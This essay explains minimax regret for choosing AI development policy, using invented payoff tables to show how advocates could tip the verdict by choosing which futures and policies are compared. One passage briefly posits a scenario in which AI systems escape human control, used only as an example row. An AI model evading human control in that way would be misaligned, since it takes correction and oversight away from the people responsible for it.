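# How advocates can steer AI policy by choosing the scenarios and options that are compared

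## How minimax regret compares policies when no one agrees on the odds

Minimax regret is a rule from decision theory for choosing a course of action when nobody can say how likely the possible futures are. An analyst lists the futures that seem possible and the available policies, then scores how well each policy would turn out in each future. For each policy, the analyst finds the future in which it would fall furthest short of the best policy for that future. The analyst then chooses the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest. The rule comes from statistics in the early 1950s, and economists now apply it to problems such as setting climate targets and choosing medical treatments.

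Minimax regret is an obvious candidate for artificial intelligence (AI) policy, because governments have to decide how fast to let companies build more capable systems while experts disagree about how much harm those systems will do. Its main attraction is that it needs no agreement on the odds. But its result depends heavily on which futures and policies the analyst includes, so someone who wants a certain policy to win can try to influence those choices without changing the arithmetic.

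### Why a government might do without probabilities

The standard way to compare policies is to give each possible future a probability, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results. The first problem with doing this for AI is that no one agrees on the probabilities.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. Assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was 10% or higher for 18 of the 24 risks. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The average was 21.5% for the risk that AI systems acquire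 dangerous capabilities.

A ministry could put 21.5% into its calculation, but the figure is weaker than it looks. Saeri and colleagues warn that their numbers summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the scale of harm could move a risk across the 10% line. An average also hides disagreement. If everyone on a panel answers 20%, the average is the same as if a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. A $100 billion loss and a million deaths also both count as catastrophe on this scale, though they probably call for different policies.

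In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) thinks some regulators face a deeper problem than noisy estimates, because they can name the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to them. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this *uncertainty*, to distinguish it from *risk*, where people can also attach probabilities to the outcomes. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI produces horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and on what basis anyone could answer.

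The economist Milton Friedman did not accept the distinction. He held that one may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply such numbers. Sunstein agrees that choices imply numbers, but he says the same is true of his two Labradors and gives a regulator no reason to act on the numbers. He also concedes that pure uncertainty is "pretty rare". Often a regulator can at least say, for example, that the chance of disaster is between 1% and 5%.

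For AI, a government can average the defensible probabilities if they all lead to the same policy. But if their range is wide enough that the best policy changes within it, the result of averaging mostly depends on which expert the government decided to believe.

### Scenarios, options, payoffs and regret

A *scenario* is a description of one way the future could go that the decision-maker can't control. The scenarios in a comparison form the *scenario set*. The policies being compared are the *options*, which make up the *option menu*.

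A *payoff* is a number for how good the result is when a given option is used in a given scenario. It involves a good deal of hidden judgement, because it has to combine lives, income, security and whatever else the government cares about. The differences between payoffs also have to be meaningful, because the next step is to subtract one from another, and a ranking from best to worst doesn't allow that.

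An option's *regret* in a scenario is the best payoff on the menu minus the option's own payoff. An option with zero regret is the best available choice for that scenario.

*Minimax regret* is a decision rule that picks the option whose largest regret across the scenario set is smallest. Some planners call it *least worst regret*. The *verdict* is the option a decision rule picks from a given table.

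The economist Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, writes the rule compactly. Let $C$ be the option menu, $S$ the scenario set, and $w(c, s)$ the payoff of option $c$ in scenario $s$. Then

$$\text{regret}(c, s) = \max_{d \in C} w(d, s) - w(c, s)$$

and the rule solves

$$\min_{c \in C} \; \max_{s \in S} \; \text{regret}(c, s).$$

In each scenario, the regret of option $c$ is the best possible payoff minus the payoff of $c$. An option's score is its largest regret across all scenarios, and minimax regret chooses the option with the lowest score. Manski describes this option as uniformly nearest to optimal, meaning that whichever scenario occurs, its payoff falls short of the best possible by no more than its score, and no other available option guarantees a smaller limit.

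### A table with three policies and five futures

Suppose a government compares three options across five scenarios. *Accelerate* lets companies develop AI as fast as they can, with few limits. *Gated* allows development in stages, each conditional on tests. *Pause* halts the development of more capable systems. The payoffs below are invented round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and are not evidence about the merits of any real policy.

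| Scenario | What happens | Accelerate | Gated | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | AI is safe and very useful | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Modest | AI brings ordinary benefits | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Correctable | Harms appear, and people can repair them | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| Severe | Dangerous systems arrive fast | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Rivalry | A rival does not slow down | 90 | 40 | 25 |

An option is *dominated* if another option does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Decision theorists almost unanimously reject dominated options. No policy in this table is dominated, because each does better than each of the others in at least one scenario, so the government needs a rule for choosing among them.

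To get the regrets, take the best payoff in each row and subtract.

| Scenario | Best payoff | Regret of Accelerate | Regret of Gated | Regret of Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 70 = 30 | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| Modest | 60 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 60 − 50 = 10 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Correctable | 80 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 80 − 75 = 5 | 80 − 80 = 0 |
| Severe | 80 | 80 − 0 = 80 | 80 − 30 = 50 | 80 − 80 = 0 |
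| Rivalry | 90 | 90 − 90 = 0 | 90 − 40 = 50 | 90 − 25 = 65 |
| **Largest regret** | | **80** | **50** | **65** |

Gated wins with a largest regret of 50, against 65 for Pause and 80 for Accelerate.

Gated comes second in all five scenarios but wins overall, because minimax regret ranks policies only by their largest shortfall from the best policy in any scenario. Accelerate is best in three scenarios but finishes last, because in the Severe scenario it scores 80 points below a pause.

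The largest regrets are all in the Severe and Rivalry rows. Accelerate loses because of its regret in Severe, Pause loses because of its regret in Rivalry, and Gated's largest regret is 50, in both rows. The numbers in the Modest and Correctable rows could be quite different without affecting the result. So a change to the scenario set can change which policy wins, while many other changes have no effect.

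### Two other rules for the same table

The most familiar alternative is a plain average over the scenarios. Accelerate has the highest average, (100 + 60 + 60 + 0 + 90) / 5 = 62, while Gated and Pause both average 53.

Weighting the five scenarios equally isn't neutral, because it assumes that each has a 20% chance. Sunstein calls this assumption "essentially arbitrary". If the government has no grounds for choosing any particular odds, that includes equal odds.

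The policy with the highest average depends heavily on the odds. If the Severe scenario has probability $p$ and the other four share the rest equally, Accelerate averages $77.5(1-p)$ and Pause averages $46.25(1-p) + 80p$. Of the three policies, Accelerate has the highest average when $p$ is below about 28%, and Pause does when $p$ is above that. If the four figures in Sunstein's question are the odds of the Severe scenario, averaging favors Accelerate at 10% or 20% and Pause at 40% or 60%, and he thinks nobody can narrow down that range.

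There is a good argument for averaging, though, which is that minimax regret gives a far-fetched scenario as much weight as a likely one. If everyone agreed that the Severe scenario had a one in a thousand chance, Accelerate would beat Gated by almost 19 points on average, but minimax regret would still count Accelerate's regret of 80 in full. A government that has decent probabilities and ignores them is throwing away information. The rule makes sense only to the extent that the probabilities are missing or hopelessly disputed, and even then someone has to judge which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

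The other common alternative is *maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst case. The lowest payoffs are 0 for Accelerate, 30 for Gated and 25 for Pause, so maximin also picks Gated.

| Rule | Accelerate | Gated | Pause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret (smallest is best) | 80 | 50 | 65 | Gated |
| Plain average (largest is best) | 62 | 53 | 53 | Accelerate |
| Maximin (largest is best) | 0 | 30 | 25 | Gated |

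That agreement is a coincidence. Manski notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, and that the two are equivalent only in special cases, chiefly when the best achievable payoff is the same in every scenario. Regret is then a constant minus the payoff, so a policy's lowest payoff and largest regret always occur in the same scenario. In the AI table the best payoffs range from 60 to 100, so agreement isn't guaranteed.

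Two options from Sunstein's article show how minimax regret can differ from maximin. The first has a best case of 10 and a worst case of −5. The second has a best case of 15 and a worst case of −6. Maximin picks the first because its worst case is better, giving up 5 points of possible gain to avoid 1 point of possible loss. If both options do well in the same future and badly in the same future, the first has a largest regret of 5 and the second has a largest regret of 1, so minimax regret picks the second.

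Maximin compares policies by their worst outcomes, while minimax regret compares them by how far each could fall short of the best policy for a given scenario. A future that ruins every policy equally can leave them all tied under maximin, but it adds no regret to any of them because no choice would have helped. Minimax regret also counts a missed benefit as a loss, so Pause has a regret of 60 in the Easy scenario even though nothing goes wrong.

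Whether minimax regret improves on maximin depends on how much one minds missing out on benefits. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable when three conditions hold together: probabilities are unavailable, the chooser cares very little for gains above a secure minimum, and the rejected options have outcomes one can hardly accept. Someone who believes that AI threatens human survival, and that its benefits can wait, may well think all three hold. Sunstein doubts the condition about gains. He argues that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. This is a reason to prefer minimax regret only for readers who share his doubt.

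### Where the rule came from, and one current use

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the worst-case rule in a 1950 book, as a reasonable approach for someone with no prior probabilities. Leonard Savage, also a statistician, reviewed the book in 1951. He called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and complained that in some problems it would have people act as if in complete ignorance, however much relevant evidence they gathered. He proposed comparing each action with the best action for the same state of the world.

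Savage called this quantity "loss" and found the word "regret" too emotional, according to the history in Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019). The word seems to have come from the mathematician John Milnor, also in 1951. Savage, whose minimax regret is the best-known rule for choosing without probabilities, went on to develop the theory of personal probability, the best-known case for always assigning them. Friedman later invoked that theory against Knight.

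Under minimax regret, adding or removing a third option can reverse the ranking of two others, a technical weakness that theorists recognised early on. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) treats this as a widespread problem, but allows that minimax regret may match how people often decide when they have little information.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) compares climate policies by their regret. The researchers used 100 versions of the models that economists use to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The versions differ in their assumptions about population and growth, the climate, the cost of cuts, and the damage. For each version, the researchers computed the best path of emissions cuts, which gave them 100 candidate policies. They then ran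 every policy through every version and calculated the regret for each of the 10,000 combinations.

The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. When the researchers gave all 100 versions equal probability and maximised the average instead, the resulting policy did so nearly thirty years later. The dates differ because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused, on average, about four times the regret of emitting the same amount too little. The highest regrets came mostly from futures in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth.

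That table is much richer than the one for AI above, and better founded because its scenarios come from published models. But Rennels and colleagues note that it leaves out tipping points in the climate system, includes few alternative models of what cuts would cost, and doesn't allow for policymakers learning as they go. They expect that refining the rows, the set of plausible economic futures and damage estimates, would affect their results most.

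Dominitz and Manski (2025) make the general point in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that, even when the options, payoffs and decision rule are fixed, the chosen action "can vary markedly with the specified state space", their term for the scenario set. They add that abstract decision theory has not addressed how to specify that set and treats it as entirely subjective. Decision theory also takes the menu of options as given.

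This may not matter much for a private decision, since the person who fills in the table also lives with the result. But a government choosing an AI policy gets its scenarios and options from advisers, companies, researchers and campaigners. Some of them advocate acceleration, meaning faster development with few limits. Others advocate restriction, meaning slowing development, pausing it or limiting it strictly. Both groups know which futures make their policy look good, so the result can depend on who decides what goes in the table.

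## How the choice of futures changes the verdict

Gated wins in the AI table when all five scenarios are included. An analyst can make any of the three policies win by removing scenarios, without changing any payoffs. These are the largest regrets for four scenario sets.

| Scenario set | Accelerate | Gated | Pause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, Correctable, Rivalry | 20 | 50 | 65 | Accelerate |
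| Modest, Correctable, Severe | 80 | 50 | 20 | Pause |
| All five | 80 | 50 | 65 | Gated |
| Severe, Rivalry | 80 | 50 | 65 | Gated |

Accelerate wins the first set because that set leaves out Severe, the one future in which Accelerate does very badly. Pause wins the second because that set leaves out Easy and Rivalry, the futures in which stopping has the worst consequences. Neither set looks rigged. The first has a good future, one with repairable harms and one with a dangerous competitor, and the second runs in order from mild to terrible. Three is also a normal number of futures to compare. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019), a paper on how planners in energy, climate and law use scenarios, reports that the usual advice is to stop at three to five to avoid confusing people.

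Every policy reaches its largest regret in either Severe or Rivalry. These two are the *decisive scenarios*, meaning that an analyst could remove the others without changing the verdict.

### Why two futures can be enough

The winning policy still wins if the analyst keeps, for each losing policy, only the scenario in which that policy's regret is largest. Each loser's largest regret is unchanged, and the winner's can only stay the same or fall. So however many scenarios the analyst listed, two are always enough to give the same winner among three policies, and at most nine are needed for ten.

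But many policies, such as a tax or a spending limit, can be set at any level, so the options are effectively endless. Zachary (2016) proved in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* that two scenarios are still enough if the choice is a single number and the costs are convex. A convex cost curve is shaped like a bowl, so once it starts to rise, it keeps rising.

Suppose a government sets the speed of AI development on a dial from 0 (a pause) to 100 (no limits). Each scenario has a best speed, and the regret is the square of the distance between that speed and the one chosen. If the five scenarios have best speeds of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90, the minimax regret choice is 50, halfway between 10 and 90. The regret is then 1,600 in both the first and last scenarios.

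When outcomes are measured as costs instead of payoffs, the regret of a choice $x$ in a scenario is its cost minus the lowest cost of any choice in that scenario. Let $R(x)$ be the largest regret of $x$ across the scenarios. Zachary argues as follows.

1. Draw every scenario's regret as a curve. Each is a bowl that touches zero at that scenario's best choice. $R$ is the upper outline of all the curves together, and the minimax-regret choice, $x^*$, is the lowest point of the outline.
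2. At least one curve reaches the outline at $x^*$. Call its scenario K. If K's curve has its own lowest point there, the largest regret is zero, so $x^*$ is the best choice in every scenario and there is no conflict.
3. Otherwise K's curve slopes at $x^*$. Say it rises to the right, as the curve for best speed 10 does at 50. A slightly lower choice would then reduce the regret in K. But $x^*$ is already the lowest point of the outline, so there must be a second scenario, L, whose curve is equally high at $x^*$ and does not fall as the choice gets lower. Without L, a small step to the left would lower every curve that reaches the outline, and the rest would still be beneath it. The outline would drop, which is impossible at its lowest point.
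4. Because the curves are convex, they can't turn back. L's regret is larger at every choice below $x^*$, and K's is larger at every choice above it. So if the analyst keeps only K and L, $x^*$ is still the best choice.

Changing the other scenarios doesn't affect the answer as long as their curves stay at or below the same height at $x^*$. An analyst could add a hundred scenarios with best speeds between 10 and 40, and the answer would still be 50, which is faster than the best speed in 104 of the 105 scenarios. If the analyst removed the scenario with best speed 90, the answer would fall to 25.

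The proof requires a finite list of scenarios, a choice that lies on a line, and convex costs. Zachary thinks the last two conditions usually hold in practice, and claims only that, when they don't, two scenarios "very often" decide the result.

A policy may have more than one dimension. Suppose the government sets both the speed of AI development and how openly companies publish their models, and the best policies for three scenarios lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If regret grows with distance from the best policy, the best compromise is the center of the triangle. Removing any one scenario moves the compromise to the middle of a side, so all three scenarios are decisive. With $d$ policy settings and regret that is convex in those settings, at most $d + 1$ scenarios can be decisive, by Helly's theorem, a standard result in geometry.

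Costs can also rise and then fall along a dial. A short pause might be worse than either no pause or a long one if it gives up a lead without leaving time to fix anything. When costs reverse like this, step 4 fails, and a third scenario can matter even on a single dial.

The AI table also violates the convexity condition. In both Severe and Rivalry, Gated does worse than the midpoint between Pause and Accelerate, and no other spacing of the three policies along a scale would satisfy the condition in both scenarios. The table has two decisive scenarios only because it has three policies.

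Zachary's result means that counting scenarios is a poor way to judge whether a set is balanced. A long list can include futures that suit everyone while just two of them, not necessarily prominent ones, determine the verdict. The two decisive scenarios among the 19 in Zachary's electricity example were minor variants of the main ones.

One scenario can also outweigh several that rank the options differently. *Modelling Robust Lending Decisions under Climate Scenario Ambiguity* (Palaisti, 2026) uses four climate scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System to divide a bank's new lending among 16 industries, with at most 12.5% for any one. In the version that counts the premium lenders earn for taking risk, seven industries get the full 12.5% and two compete for what is left. Three of the scenarios rank transport well above food and drink. The fourth, which combines natural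 disasters with stalled climate policy, ranks food and drink higher. Minimax regret gives food and drink 8.6% and transport 3.9%. Without the fourth scenario, food and drink would probably get nothing. Palaisti varied the lending cap and the credit data but didn't rerun the model on a different set of scenarios.

### Four ways to alter a set

Adding a scenario can raise a policy's largest regret but never lower it. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (2026) describes the plans whose regret stays within some tolerance as those that are close to optimal in every scenario, so each new scenario can only rule plans out. An advocate can therefore help a policy by removing futures in which it does badly, or by adding futures in which its rivals do badly.

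**Omitting a future.** Advocates of acceleration need to remove only Severe from the AI table. Without it, Accelerate wins with a largest regret of 20, compared with 50 for Gated and 65 for Pause. Advocates of a pause have to remove both Rivalry and Easy. If they remove only Rivalry, Pause still has a regret of 60 in Easy, and Gated wins with 50.

A table doesn't show which futures were left out, so it helps to know how bad an omitted future would have to be to change the choice. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives a condition for a choice between two actions. The analyst doesn't know the payoffs in the unlisted future, but can set an upper limit on how much better the rejected action might do there. The analyst also gives every future a weight for how fully it belongs in the set. The unlisted future overturns the choice if the limit times that future's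 weight is at least as large as the rejected action's own largest weighted regret.

Without Gated, Accelerate wins the comparison with Pause over Easy, Correctable and Rivalry, where the largest regret of Pause is 65. Adding another future could reverse this choice only if Pause beat Accelerate by at least 65 points in it. Pause wins by 80 points in Severe, so adding Severe at full weight would reverse the choice. At a weight of 0.8, that lead would count as only 64 points, and Accelerate would still win.

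Someone who controls the evidence can narrow the set of futures without editing any list, because the evidence determines which possibilities an analyst has to take seriously. *Identification Design* (2025) proves that, in standard models of choosing between treatments, a designer who controls what information is available can make any single action the minimax-regret choice, whatever the truth is. The designer loses this complete control if the decision-maker can randomise, as a health service can by giving different patients different treatments. Randomising is much less practical for a national decision about whether to pause AI.

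Adding one extreme scenario can change which option wins. Suppose restriction advocates add a scenario in which AI systems escape human control, with payoffs of 0 for Accelerate, 10 for Gated and 90 for Pause. The regrets in that scenario are 90, 80 and 0, so Gated's largest regret rises to 80 and Pause wins with a largest regret of 65. Acceleration advocates could instead add a scenario in which a rival gains a permanent lead, with payoffs of 95, 10 and 0. Gated's largest regret is then 85, Pause's is 95, and Accelerate wins with 80. If both scenarios are included, Gated wins again, with 85 against 90 for Accelerate and 95 for Pause. These results depend on the invented numbers, but they show why each side would want to be the only one adding scenarios.

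**Raising or lowering the payoffs.** An advocate can keep the same scenarios but change the payoffs in one of them. If the danger signs in Severe come early enough for companies to react, Accelerate might get 35 instead of 0 and Gated 50 instead of 30. Accelerate's largest regret then falls to 45, and it beats Gated. If instead the tests in the Gated policy miss most of the dangerous systems, Gated might get 10 in Severe instead of 30. Its largest regret then rises to 70, and Pause wins. I think this is the hardest change to spot, because the names in the table stay the same and the new numbers may be defensible.

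**Presenting one future as the baseline.** Calling one scenario the baseline doesn't change the regret calculation, but it can change how people use the table. Wheatcroft and colleagues describe sets with an optimistic, a pessimistic and a neutral scenario, and readers can easily take the neutral one for a forecast. In the AI table, either Modest or Correctable could pass for neutral, but the best policy is Accelerate in Modest and Pause in Correctable. A minister who plans for the baseline and treats the other rows as side cases is no longer using minimax regret, and may not notice.

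### Averages and worst cases flip as well

The next table shows whether changing the decision rule avoids this. It applies plain averaging and maximin to the same four sets, with the scores in the order Accelerate, Gated, Pause.

| Scenario set | Average payoff | Verdict | Worst payoff | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, Correctable, Rivalry | 83, 62, 48 | Accelerate | 60, 40, 25 | Accelerate |
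| Modest, Correctable, Severe | 40, 52, 67 | Pause | 0, 30, 40 | Pause |
| All five | 62, 53, 53 | Accelerate | 0, 30, 25 | Gated |
| Severe, Rivalry | 45, 35, 53 | Pause | 0, 30, 25 | Gated |

All three rules agree on the first two sets, so an advocate who could choose the set wouldn't need to care which rule the government used. Maximin gives the same verdict as minimax regret on all four sets. Zachary's theorem also applies to maximin. He proves it first for worst-case cost, then extends it to regret by treating regrets as costs. The two decisive scenarios may differ between the two rules.

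With averaging, no single pair of scenarios decides the verdict, because every scenario affects the average. In Zachary's electricity case, leaving out one government scenario changed the equal-weight average slightly and did not change the regret answer. The average also depends on how many versions of the same future are included. If an analyst splits Severe into two scenarios with identical payoffs, the averages become 52 for Accelerate, 49 for Gated and 58 for Pause, and the verdict switches from Accelerate to Pause. The duplicate does not change the verdict under minimax regret or maximin.

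Maximin also has a weakness. Zachary notes that adding a constant to all the costs in one scenario can change the worst-case choice but never changes the regrets. Suppose the analyst measures Easy against the benefits people had hoped for, and so subtracts 100 from each payoff in that row. The payoffs become 0, −30 and −60. Maximin now picks Accelerate instead of Gated, but the regrets are still 0, 30 and 60.

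### What happened when researchers changed the set

Invented tables show that verdicts can flip, but not how often this happens in real planning models. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*. They used a standard hypothetical problem in which a town releases phosphorus into a lake and must decide how much to release each year for a century. Cutting pollution costs money, but too much pollution pushes the lake past a threshold. Five inputs are uncertain, including how much pollution arrives naturally and how fast the lake clears it.

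The researchers built 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios each, 18,000 scenarios in all. Some sets clustered around four very different futures, some ran along a line from the worst combination of inputs to the best, and some covered the whole range evenly. The researchers scored 4,611 pollution policies on each set, using measures that included minimax regret, maximin and the plain average.

The scores often differed by more than 10% between one type of scenario set and another, but the rankings were mostly similar. McPhail and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau-b, a statistic that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They found strong agreement for most measures, including minimax regret. The main exceptions were measures of the shape of the distribution, such as its skew. The number of scenarios in a set mattered less than where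 they lay.

This is reassuring about ordinary differences in method, but much less so about advocacy. All of the sets came from neutral procedures applied to the same ranges of inputs, and nobody cut out a region because a favored policy did badly there. A correlation across 4,611 policies can also be high even if the top-ranked policy changes. And the researchers found all those policies by optimizing for a single reference scenario, which may have left out policies that would do well only in very different futures. McPhail and colleagues say that their specific results probably apply only to this case. They also describe a 2012 airport-planning experiment by Kwakkel and others, in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but lost to it when they covered a wide range.

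Other water studies found more sensitivity to the choice of scenarios. In *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020), the ranking of water users by how well they withstood shortages depended on how the scenarios were sampled. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, a study of reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji River basin, searched for the best designs separately under different groups of climate scenarios, instead of ranking one fixed list. The resulting designs had "important differences". This approach may be closer to how governments work, since officials often design their options with particular futures in mind.

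*Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to rerunning a regret analysis on different sets of scenarios. It examines how Switzerland should use its limited supply of biomass, such as wood residues and manure, in a net-zero energy system in 2050, and computes regrets over 1,000 scenarios. Over the full set, making both fuels and chemicals had the smallest average regret, 39 million francs a year, and the smallest maximum, 562 million.

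The best strategy also depended on which subset of the scenarios was considered. Each subset was defined by one or two conditions and contained about 143 or 20 scenarios. Making hydrogen was best only where there was plenty of permanent storage for carbon dioxide, and making chemicals was best where storage was scarce. High recycling rates and plentiful imports of chemicals favored biofuels. So an adviser who persuaded the government that storage would be plentiful could change the recommendation without disputing any cost figures.

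These subset results use average regret, so they don't directly test the minimax rule. Over the full set, hydrogen's maximum regret was only 31 million francs higher than the winner's, even though its average regret was more than four times as high. Each maximum comes from a single scenario of the 1,000, so removing one or two scenarios might reverse the order.

The largest regrets in Rennels and colleagues' climate analysis occur in futures where warming does lasting damage to growth, and they did not rerun the analysis without those futures. The maximum regret from emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon is about fifteen times the maximum from emitting the same amount too little. They did check another rule, which picks the policy with the smallest average regret, and that policy also reaches net-zero emissions in 2050. This is some evidence that the date doesn't depend on one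 extreme scenario, though a few very large regrets can also raise an average.

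## How the list of options changes the verdict

An analyst can keep all five scenarios and every payoff and still change the winner by changing which policies are compared. In the original table, Gated won and Pause came second, so the government wasn't going to choose Pause. Yet if the analyst removes Pause, Accelerate wins, with a largest regret of 30 against 50 for Gated.

The next comparison puts Pause back and adds *Halt*, a full stop that also withdraws AI systems already in use. Halt's payoffs, in the order of the table, are 20, 20, 60, 100 and 5. It beats the other three policies only in the Severe scenario. These are the new regrets.

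| Scenario | Best payoff | Accelerate | Gated | Pause | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Modest | 60 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Correctable | 80 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Severe | 100 | 100 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Rivalry | 90 | 0 | 50 | 65 | 85 |
| **Largest regret** | | **100** | **70** | **65** | **85** |

Halt loses, but Pause now beats Gated by 65 to 70. This is *menu dependence*, where the ranking of two options changes because someone adds or removes a third.

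### Why a losing option matters

Adding Halt raises the best payoff in Severe from 80 to 100, which adds 20 to the regret of every other policy in that row. Pause had no regret there, so its regret in Severe rises only to 20, and its largest regret is still the one in Rivalry. Gated's largest regret does rise, because Severe was already one of its two worst rows. The verdict flips only if Halt's payoff in Severe is above 95.

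Removing Pause has the opposite effect. The best available payoff in Severe drops from 80 to 30, so Accelerate's regret there falls from 80 to 30 and Gated's falls from 50 to 0. But Gated still has a regret of 50 in Rivalry, now the largest in the table.

Under this rule, a new option can change the ranking of the others only if it is strictly better than every other option in at least one scenario. An advocate therefore gains nothing by adding a weak policy to make another look good. *Maximin Safety* (2015) makes this point about the decoy effect, in which inferior extra options do influence people who choose by instinct.

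With only two options, the winner is the one with the biggest lead in any one scenario. Accelerate's biggest lead over Gated is 50 points, in Rivalry, and Gated's biggest lead over Accelerate is 30, in Severe, so Accelerate wins. The next table gives each policy's largest regret for every menu of two or three of the original policies.

| Menu | Accelerate | Gated | Pause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
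| All three | 80 | 50 | 65 | Gated |
| Accelerate, Gated | 30 | 50 | | Accelerate |
| Gated, Pause | | 50 | 30 | Pause |
| Accelerate, Pause | 80 | | 65 | Pause |

The Gated option loses to each of the others head to head but wins when all three are compared. It wins only with both radical options on the list, because each raises the standard for judging the options in the scenario where the other does worst. An advocate of the compromise therefore has a reason to insist that the government consider the radical options too.

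*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* shows that head-to-head results can form a cycle. Suppose options X, Y and Z have payoffs of (0, 1, 3), (3, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0) across three scenarios. Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z, because in each pair the winner leads by 3 in one scenario, while the loser never leads by more than 2. If a committee compares two options first and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of comparison determines the policy.

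### How far an added option can move the verdict

The same paper proves a stronger result. If a policy is strictly the best in at least one scenario, adding one suitably designed option can make it the minimax-regret choice. The designer picks a scenario in which the favored policy is the best and invents an option that does far better in that scenario and terribly in all the others. This raises every existing policy's regret in the chosen scenario by the same amount, which the designer makes large enough that each policy's greatest regret occurs there. The favored policy has the smallest regret in that scenario, so the minimax-regret rule selects it over the other existing policies. The rule rejects the invented option because of its large regret in the other scenarios.

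Advocates of acceleration could do this by adding *Sprint*, a crash program to outbuild the rival. Suppose it scores 125 in Rivalry and 10 everywhere else. Gated's regret in Rivalry rises to 85 and Pause's to 100. Accelerate wins because its largest regret is still 80, while Sprint's is 90. If Halt is also on the list, Accelerate's largest regret is 100 and Gated wins again with 85.

The theorem puts no limit on how good the invented option can be in its chosen scenario, but a real ministry would presumably question a policy with an absurdly high payoff. Neither Halt nor Sprint needs such a payoff. Halt's 100 in Severe is no higher than Accelerate's 100 in Easy.

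### Averages and worst cases keep their order

An option's average and worst payoffs don't depend on which other options are considered. Accelerate averages 62 points, and Gated's worst payoff is 30. Halt averages 41 and has a worst payoff of 5. With or without Halt or Pause, Accelerate has the highest average and Gated has the best worst case. A new option could win under either rule, but it couldn't reverse the order of two others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same observation about a close relative of maximin that takes the worst case over a range of probabilities.

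*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* proves that a rule based on regret can avoid menu dependence, in which a third option affects the order of two others, only if it uses a weighted average of each option's regrets. The result covers any rule that scores three or more options by applying a continuous formula to each option's regrets, as long as a larger regret never improves the score.

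1. Improving the third option, once it is the best in some scenario, raises the other two options' regrets there by equal amounts. Their order must stay the same. The argument applies to each scenario in turn, so adding the same list of amounts to both options' regrets can never change their order or break a tie.
2. Suppose two lists of regrets tie. Then the list halfway between them ties with both. If going halfway made the score worse, going the other half would make it worse again, by step 1, and the two ends couldn't tie. Repeating the argument shows that every list on the line through the two also ties.
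3. The sets of tied lists are therefore flat, and by step 1 they are parallel. A formula with flat, parallel sets of ties is a weighted sum. No weight can be negative, since larger regrets never help, so the analyst can scale the weights to add up to one. They are then probabilities.

Choosing the option with the lowest weighted average regret gives the same result as choosing the one with the highest weighted average payoff, because the two averages add up to the same total for every option. So a government that wants a regret rule whose verdict doesn't depend on which other options are listed has to assign probabilities to the scenarios, even though it adopted a regret rule to avoid doing so.

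Maximin escapes this result because it isn't a function of regrets. The paper gives slight evidence, though, that maximin performs worse on average. In simulations with two equally likely scenarios, three options and random costs between 0 and 1, minimax regret produced an average cost of 0.329, against 0.343 for maximin. This advantage is only about 4%, and the simulated tables had no structure, so it would hardly settle the matter for a ministry worried about manipulation.

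### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under minimax regret, the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available, even if nobody chooses the third. This violates one version of a principle that economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection in 1954, in an article that Manski quotes. He described a case in which the rule picks the third of four strategies, but picks the second if the fourth becomes unavailable. He wrote that an undesirable strategy "should not have an influence on the choice among the remaining strategies." The AI table fits his description, with Halt as the fourth strategy. Manski points out that Chernoff gave no further argument and was reporting what seemed reasonable to him. Some modern theorists, including the economist Ken Binmore, agree with Chernoff.

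The violation means that no single ranking from best to worst can describe a regret minimiser's choices. For the AI table, the ranking would have to put Gated above Accelerate when Pause is available and below it when Pause is not. *Choice Structures in Games* gives an example with a tie, in which a player, Ida, is indifferent between three of her four actions. When one of those three is removed, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other.

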